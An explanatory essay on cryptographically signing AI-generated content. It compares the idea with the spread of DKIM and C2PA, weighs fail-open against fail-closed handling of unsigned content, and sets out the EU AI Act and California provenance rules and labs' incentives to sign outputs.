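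The formula also treats all AI posts alike, although people who want to deceive others have the most reason to remove a signature. The 15 surviving signatures probably belong to people who didn't mind revealing that they had used AI. If 40 of the 300 AI posts came from a campaign that pretended to be local residents, its organisers would make sure none of them had a signature. k could therefore be close to zero for the posts that worry the moderator most, no matter how many other users kept their signatures.

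Labeling unsigned content "human-made" or "no AI detected" would be a mistake, since many readers would take either label as reassurance. OpenAI's checking tool avoids this by reporting no firm conclusion about a file's origin when it finds neither a manifest nor a watermark.

A missing signature can be informative within a group that has agreed to sign. Suppose a newspaper requires its photographers to use cameras that attach a C2PA manifest. If one photographer's pictures arrive without manifests, the editor has good reason to ask why. Crocker and colleagues make a similar exception for organisations that exchange only signed mail. But the editor can't conclude anything from a reader's photo with no manifest, because most phones and old cameras don't attach one.

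### When to fail closed

The best argument for failing open is that accidents may be far more common than attacks. If one answer in a thousand lost its signature by accident, a provider serving 100 million answers a day would trigger 100,000 false alarms daily, and users would soon ignore the warning. On the open web, rejecting unsigned text would also exclude people who write their own text and small developers who have never published a key.

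If unsigned content is never treated worse than signed content, attackers can keep removing signatures and careless providers have little reason to start adding them. Readers can't be expected to make up for this, because few people notice when a mark is missing. Large receivers can apply pressure instead, as the big mail services did in 2024 when they began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their email.

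Failing closed seems right for the hospital's software once X has promised to seal everything and has tested that promise with its customers. The software knows which provider it contacted, a false answer could hurt somebody, and an accidental failure is easy to correct, because the software can ask again and get a new answer with a new seal. Bob's mail server had no such option in 2014, because the mailing list would only have sent the same altered message again.

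For public posts and pictures, failing open is the only workable rule, even though it lets forgers remove signatures without consequence. A forum that hid everything without a valid signature would hide 985 of the 1,000 posts, including all 700 that people wrote themselves.

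## How DKIM spread, and who could spread signing of AI outputs

Yahoo introduced DKIM's forerunner, DomainKeys, in 2004. Engineers then combined it with a similar design from Cisco, and the IETF published the result as DKIM in 2007. Crocker and colleagues revised the standard in 2011, and domains still use that version. During these years, neither the law nor the big mail services required domains to sign their mail.

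Adoption looks very different depending on what one counts:

| What was counted | Date | Share with DKIM |
|---|---|---|
| Messages at 21 servers running OpenDKIM | 2010–2011 | About 28% |
| Messages arriving at Gmail | 2013 | 76.9% |
| Messages arriving at Gmail | April 2015 | 83% |
| Messages arriving at Gmail | February 2016 | 86.8% |
| The million most popular domains | Published in 2022 | At least 28.1% |
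| Domains in that million that receive mail | Published in 2022 | At least 37.0% |

The Gmail figures for 2013 and 2016 come from Google's *Internet-wide efforts to fight email phishing are working* (2013, updated 2016). The last two rows come from Wang and colleagues. Their figures are several years newer than Gmail's but lower, so growth over time can't explain the gap.

### Counting messages and counting domains

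Most of the gap probably exists because a few domains send most of the world's email. Suppose ten domains send 1,000 messages between them. Two large mail services send 850 and sign them all, and eight small businesses send the other 150 unsigned. Then 85% of the messages are signed, but only 20% of the domains sign.

Gmail's numbers fit this explanation. Between 2013 and 2016, the number of domains whose signed mail reached Gmail in a typical week rose from half a million to over two million, but the share of messages that were signed rose by only ten percentage points. Most of the big senders had evidently started signing by 2013, and the domains that joined later added little mail.

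Wang and colleagues' search method also lowers their figures. About a quarter of the domains on their starting list of popular websites had no server for receiving mail. They also had to guess the selectors and tried the 40 most common ones on each domain, so a domain with an unusual selector appeared not to sign. This error is probably small, because trying more than 40 selectors in a trial on 10,000 domains turned up few additional keys.

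Mail services that sign for their customers can add many domains at once to the count of those using DKIM, as Google did with a key its customers shared.

Adoption also varied by country and by type of organisation. Among domains that receive mail, 71.3% of .edu domains, which belong mostly to American universities, had a DKIM key. The share was 58.6% for Australia's .au, 13.9% for Japan's .jp and 7.8% for China's .cn.

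The researchers also tested 24 large mail providers. They sent a message from an account at each one and looked for a signature. Then they sent each provider signed mail and watched whether it looked up their key in DNS. All 24 did, which shows that they check signatures but not that they treat unsigned mail differently. Only 18 signed their own mail. Of the other six, four were Chinese (139.com, 21cn.com, Sina and Sohu), one was Polish and one was South Korean.

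Upgrades to DKIM also spread slowly. In January 2018 the IETF told signers to stop using SHA-1, a hash function with known weaknesses. In the mail logs from 2020, 65.9% of domains still used it.

### When receivers began to insist

In 2022 Gmail began to require SPF or DKIM authentication for all mail sent to its users. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages users received then fell by 75%. Some of that drop came from senders who began to authenticate their mail and some from mail that Gmail turned away, so the figure doesn't show how many domains adopted DKIM because of the rule.

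By then, Google could enforce a strict rule with little risk to legitimate mail, because as early as 2016, 97.4% of the non-spam mail reaching Gmail came from senders that used SPF or DKIM.

In February 2024, Gmail introduced stricter rules for bulk senders, meaning anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages to Gmail addresses in one day. These senders must use SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy, although a policy of "none" is enough. They must also let people unsubscribe with one click and keep their rate of spam reports from users below a limit. Yahoo, which had introduced DomainKeys twenty years earlier, supported the change.

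Companies that sell email services credit these rules with 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a number they attribute to Google. Kumaran reports that Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day in 2023, so the reduction equals about 18 days of blocked mail. The same companies report that in November 2025 Gmail began to reject more of the bulk mail that breaks the rules.

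Gmail's requirement came 18 years after DomainKeys, when most of the mail people wanted already complied. DKIM therefore became common for other reasons, and requirements from receivers brought in the stragglers. They worked because a shop with a large mailing list needs to reach its customers at Gmail and can comply by changing its own settings.

### Platforms and browsers

For AI-made pictures and video, the nearest equivalents of Gmail are the big social networks, and several of them belong to C2PA. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024. According to C2PA, TikTok, which was already a member, joined the committee in July 2026.

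Membership is a poor measure of how widely Content Credentials are used. According to a summary on C2PA's news page, "more than 6,000 members and affiliates" have live applications of them. But Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* gives 6,000 as the size of its own community, which anyone interested can join. C2PA's full announcement mentions only "thousands of companies and organizations" that implement or contribute to the standard. None of these pages gives a number comparable to Gmail's, such as the share of uploaded pictures that arrive with a valid manifest.

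The public list of products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme, which began in late 2025, is better evidence. DKIM never had such a programme, and its verifiers sometimes disagree. Wang and colleagues found 2,522 popular domains with two different keys under one selector, which the standard forbids. Google accepted a signature only if the last key was correct, Mail.ru accepted it if either was, and Outlook and Yahoo rejected it. Testing products before release should prevent some such disagreements.

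Google's Pixel 10 phone and a professional video camera from Sony support Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative writes that the phone put provenance "into the hands of millions of people". These potential signers would mostly sign photographs.

A social network could not copy Gmail's rule and refuse every picture without a manifest, because it would lose most of its users' photos. But it could keep the manifests that arrive with pictures and show people what is in them. In February 2024, Meta announced that it would identify and label AI-made content on its platforms (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

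Browser makers have changed website owners' habits before. In 2018 Chrome began to mark all unencrypted pages as "Not secure", and owners could remove the warning by turning on encryption. A similar warning on pictures without manifests would appear on almost every page, and page owners often couldn't recover a manifest that somebody else had removed. An icon on pictures with manifests would be more useful. It would slightly reward honest publishers, though it wouldn't penalize forgers.

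### What European law requires

Governments can regulate AI providers as well as platforms. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark what their systems generate and to make the marks detectable. The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*.

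The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding but show how regulators are likely to read the law. They confirm that text is covered, with some large exceptions:

- very short outputs, such as single words and image captions
- source code, including comments that form part of it
- messages that pass only between machines
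- corrections of grammar and spelling, and translations

A summary does need a mark, and so does a rewrite that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. The same chatbot may correct one letter and summarise the next, so its provider has to tell the two tasks apart or mark the output of both.

The duty is to show that content is artificial, whereas a DKIM signature shows only which domain takes responsibility for it. The guidelines mention cryptographic proof of origin as one acceptable technique, but a provider's whole solution must be robust, which includes surviving common alterations as far as technically feasible. A signature that fails when a word processor changes one space would probably not be enough by itself.

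Signatures do better on interoperability, another of the law's requirements. Under the guidelines, detection should rely on public standards that anyone can implement, ideally with software that runs on the reader's own device. Where no such standard exists yet, as with watermarks, a provider may use its own detection tool for now. A public key in DNS would already let any reader check a signature without the provider's tool.

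Platforms have much lighter duties. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms that only distribute content to preserve the marks, but they are not liable under the AI Act if they don't.

In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how providers can comply. It generally calls for at least two kinds of mark. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes the first as metadata with a digital signature and a time stamp, for formats that can hold it, such as images and PDFs. The second is an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata, although the code doesn't name it.

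The code exempts ordinary text from the first requirement, on the grounds that it can't carry metadata. C2PA would disagree, since it uses invisible characters to attach a manifest to plain text. The exemption matches the position of those in the Unicode debate who wanted to keep metadata out of plain text. The code still requires a watermark in text of 200 tokens or more, roughly 150 English words.

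Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the part of the code that covers marking, according to the European Commission. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners that Google already has for its SynthID watermark. If a few companies produce most AI content, signing by those companies could quickly cover most of it, just as a few mail services account for most signed email. People who run open models at home would then resemble the many small domains that don't sign their email.

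The AI Act also requires some labels that people can see. Anyone who uses AI professionally must disclose deepfakes and label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper that checks its AI-written articles can publish them without one.

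### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems make, but not in text. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. Flores wants much the same fields in a seal, plus a hash of the prompt. The disclosure must be very hard to remove, as far as technically feasible, and the provider must offer a free tool for reading it.

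Lawmakers widened the act on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the act used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users, and now covers any generative system that the public in California can use. The amended version, published by CalMatters (2026), still doesn't require disclosures for generated text.

California's rules for platforms go further than Europe's. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will require any social network, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or search engine with more than two million monthly users to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users about it and let them inspect it. The platform must also not knowingly remove such data, or a digital signature, where keeping it is technically feasible.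 Each violation can cost $5,000, and each day counts as a new violation.

The bill doesn't limit this duty to images, video and audio. If somebody posts text containing a C2PA manifest, a large platform may have to preserve the manifest, even though no California law required the provider to add one. Nobody has tested this reading in court.

| Rule | Images, audio and video | Text |
|---|---|---|
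| EU AI Act, for providers | A machine-readable mark and a means of detecting it | The same, apart from the exceptions above |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signed metadata where the format allows it, and a watermark | A watermark from 200 tokens; no signed metadata for ordinary text |
| California, for providers | A hidden disclosure and a free tool for reading it | Nothing |
| California, for large platforms from 2027 | Detect, show and preserve standard provenance data | Possibly the same, if the text carries such data |

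In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the group that drafted the European marking rules describe them as aligned with California's. That description is fair for pictures but not for text. Neither European nor California law requires a provider to sign a chatbot's answer or publish a key under its domain.

California also tries to cover open models. From 2027, a website that offers models for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required disclosures. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can still try to turn the disclosures off.

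### The resale argument

If the law doesn't require providers to sign answers, they will do so only if they want to. The blogger meawoppl claims in *Sign your outputs* that signing would take a lab "an afternoon of engineering work" and that labs hesitate because of money.

The argument is that a lab would lose a sale each time someone reused a signed answer. For example, a customer might pay $0.03 for a model's analysis of a contract. The customer can already copy the text for other people, but those people have only the customer's word that the model wrote it. With a signature, a hundred other people could verify the analysis and rely on it, and the lab would still have earned only $0.03. meawoppl imagines websites that accept signed answers as payment, and users who combine answers that three different people bought into a product that thousands use.

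But the price in the example undermines the argument. Someone who has the contract can ask the model about it for the same three cents, choose their own questions and perhaps use a newer model. They have little reason to pay more than that for a second-hand answer, or to look for one. When they do need the original answer, they usually want to prove what the model told somebody on a certain day. A new answer can't prove that, so the lab doesn't lose a sale by its reuse.

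Resale is a more serious threat when an answer is expensive. If an AI agent's market study costs $500, ten companies might well share one signed copy. Even then, they could share an unsigned copy if they trusted the company that commissioned it.

Signing could also bring in customers. Let r be the share of a lab's sales that signed copies replace, and g the growth in the remaining sales because customers value signatures. The lab earns more if

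```
(1 − r) × (1 + g) > 1
```

If signed copies replaced 2% of sales, growth of slightly more than 2% would make up for it. The lab could also charge extra for a signature. The post doesn't estimate r or g, and it doesn't quote anyone at a lab, so its explanation of the labs' motives is a guess.

The labs' behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI has attached signed manifests to images since 2024, before any of these laws applied, so it doesn't object to proof of origin in general. But few people value a picture because they can prove which model made it, whereas that proof is the reason for signing a legal analysis. The companies that joined the European code had the AI Act to consider, and the code doesn't commit them to signing text.

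Two other explanations seem at least as likely. One is liability, since a lab's lawyers may not want customers to hold lasting proof that its model gave bad advice. The other is a lack of demand, since word processors, forums and courts have no standard way to check a signed answer. To sign its outputs, a lab would also have to manage its keys for years and get the cloud companies that sell its models to pass the signatures on.

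### Who would want a signature

A shop signs its newsletter to get it into customers' inboxes, so it both does the work of signing and gets the benefit. With AI content, the provider would sign, the user would decide whether to keep the signature, and the benefit would go mostly to readers. Someone who posts a generated picture gets no more attention for keeping the signature, and may get less.

C2PA can also appeal to photographers, because a manifest from a camera helps show that a picture is real. It may therefore spread faster among people who want to prove they didn't use AI than among people who used it.

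meawoppl suggests several situations in which a user would want a signed answer, though some are more convincing than others. An insurance applicant could submit a signed risk analysis, but could also run the model twenty times and submit the most favourable result. The insurer would do better to run the model itself. A contractor could prove that a certain model wrote part of a report. The post adds that contractors could prove they did not use certain tools, but a signature can't show that, because anyone can leave out the signed answers they would rather not mention.

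Researchers have a better reason to use signed outputs. A paper about how chatbots answer medical questions could include the signed answers, and reviewers could check that the researchers hadn't altered them. The researchers might still have left out inconvenient answers, but they couldn't have invented any without the provider's key.

Software development is probably the most promising area for spreading signed AI outputs. A company could refuse to add new code to its product until a particular model had reviewed it and the provider had signed the review. Programs would pass the review along without changing a byte and check the signature within minutes. The company would also have to compare the signed hash of the prompt with the hash of its own standard instructions, because otherwise a programmer could tell the model to approve the code.

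Customers of routing services are in a similar position, because their software can check each answer as it arrives. In both cases, someone has a reason to ask for signatures and can refuse unsigned answers, as Gmail does with bulk mail.

The new laws mostly do not cover these cases. The European guidelines exempt source code and messages between machines, and California's duties for providers don't apply to text. Any pressure to sign would have to come from large customers. A hospital group or a bank that buys millions of answers a month could make signatures a condition of its contract. It needs only its own provider to sign, so it would not have to wait 18 years for others to start.
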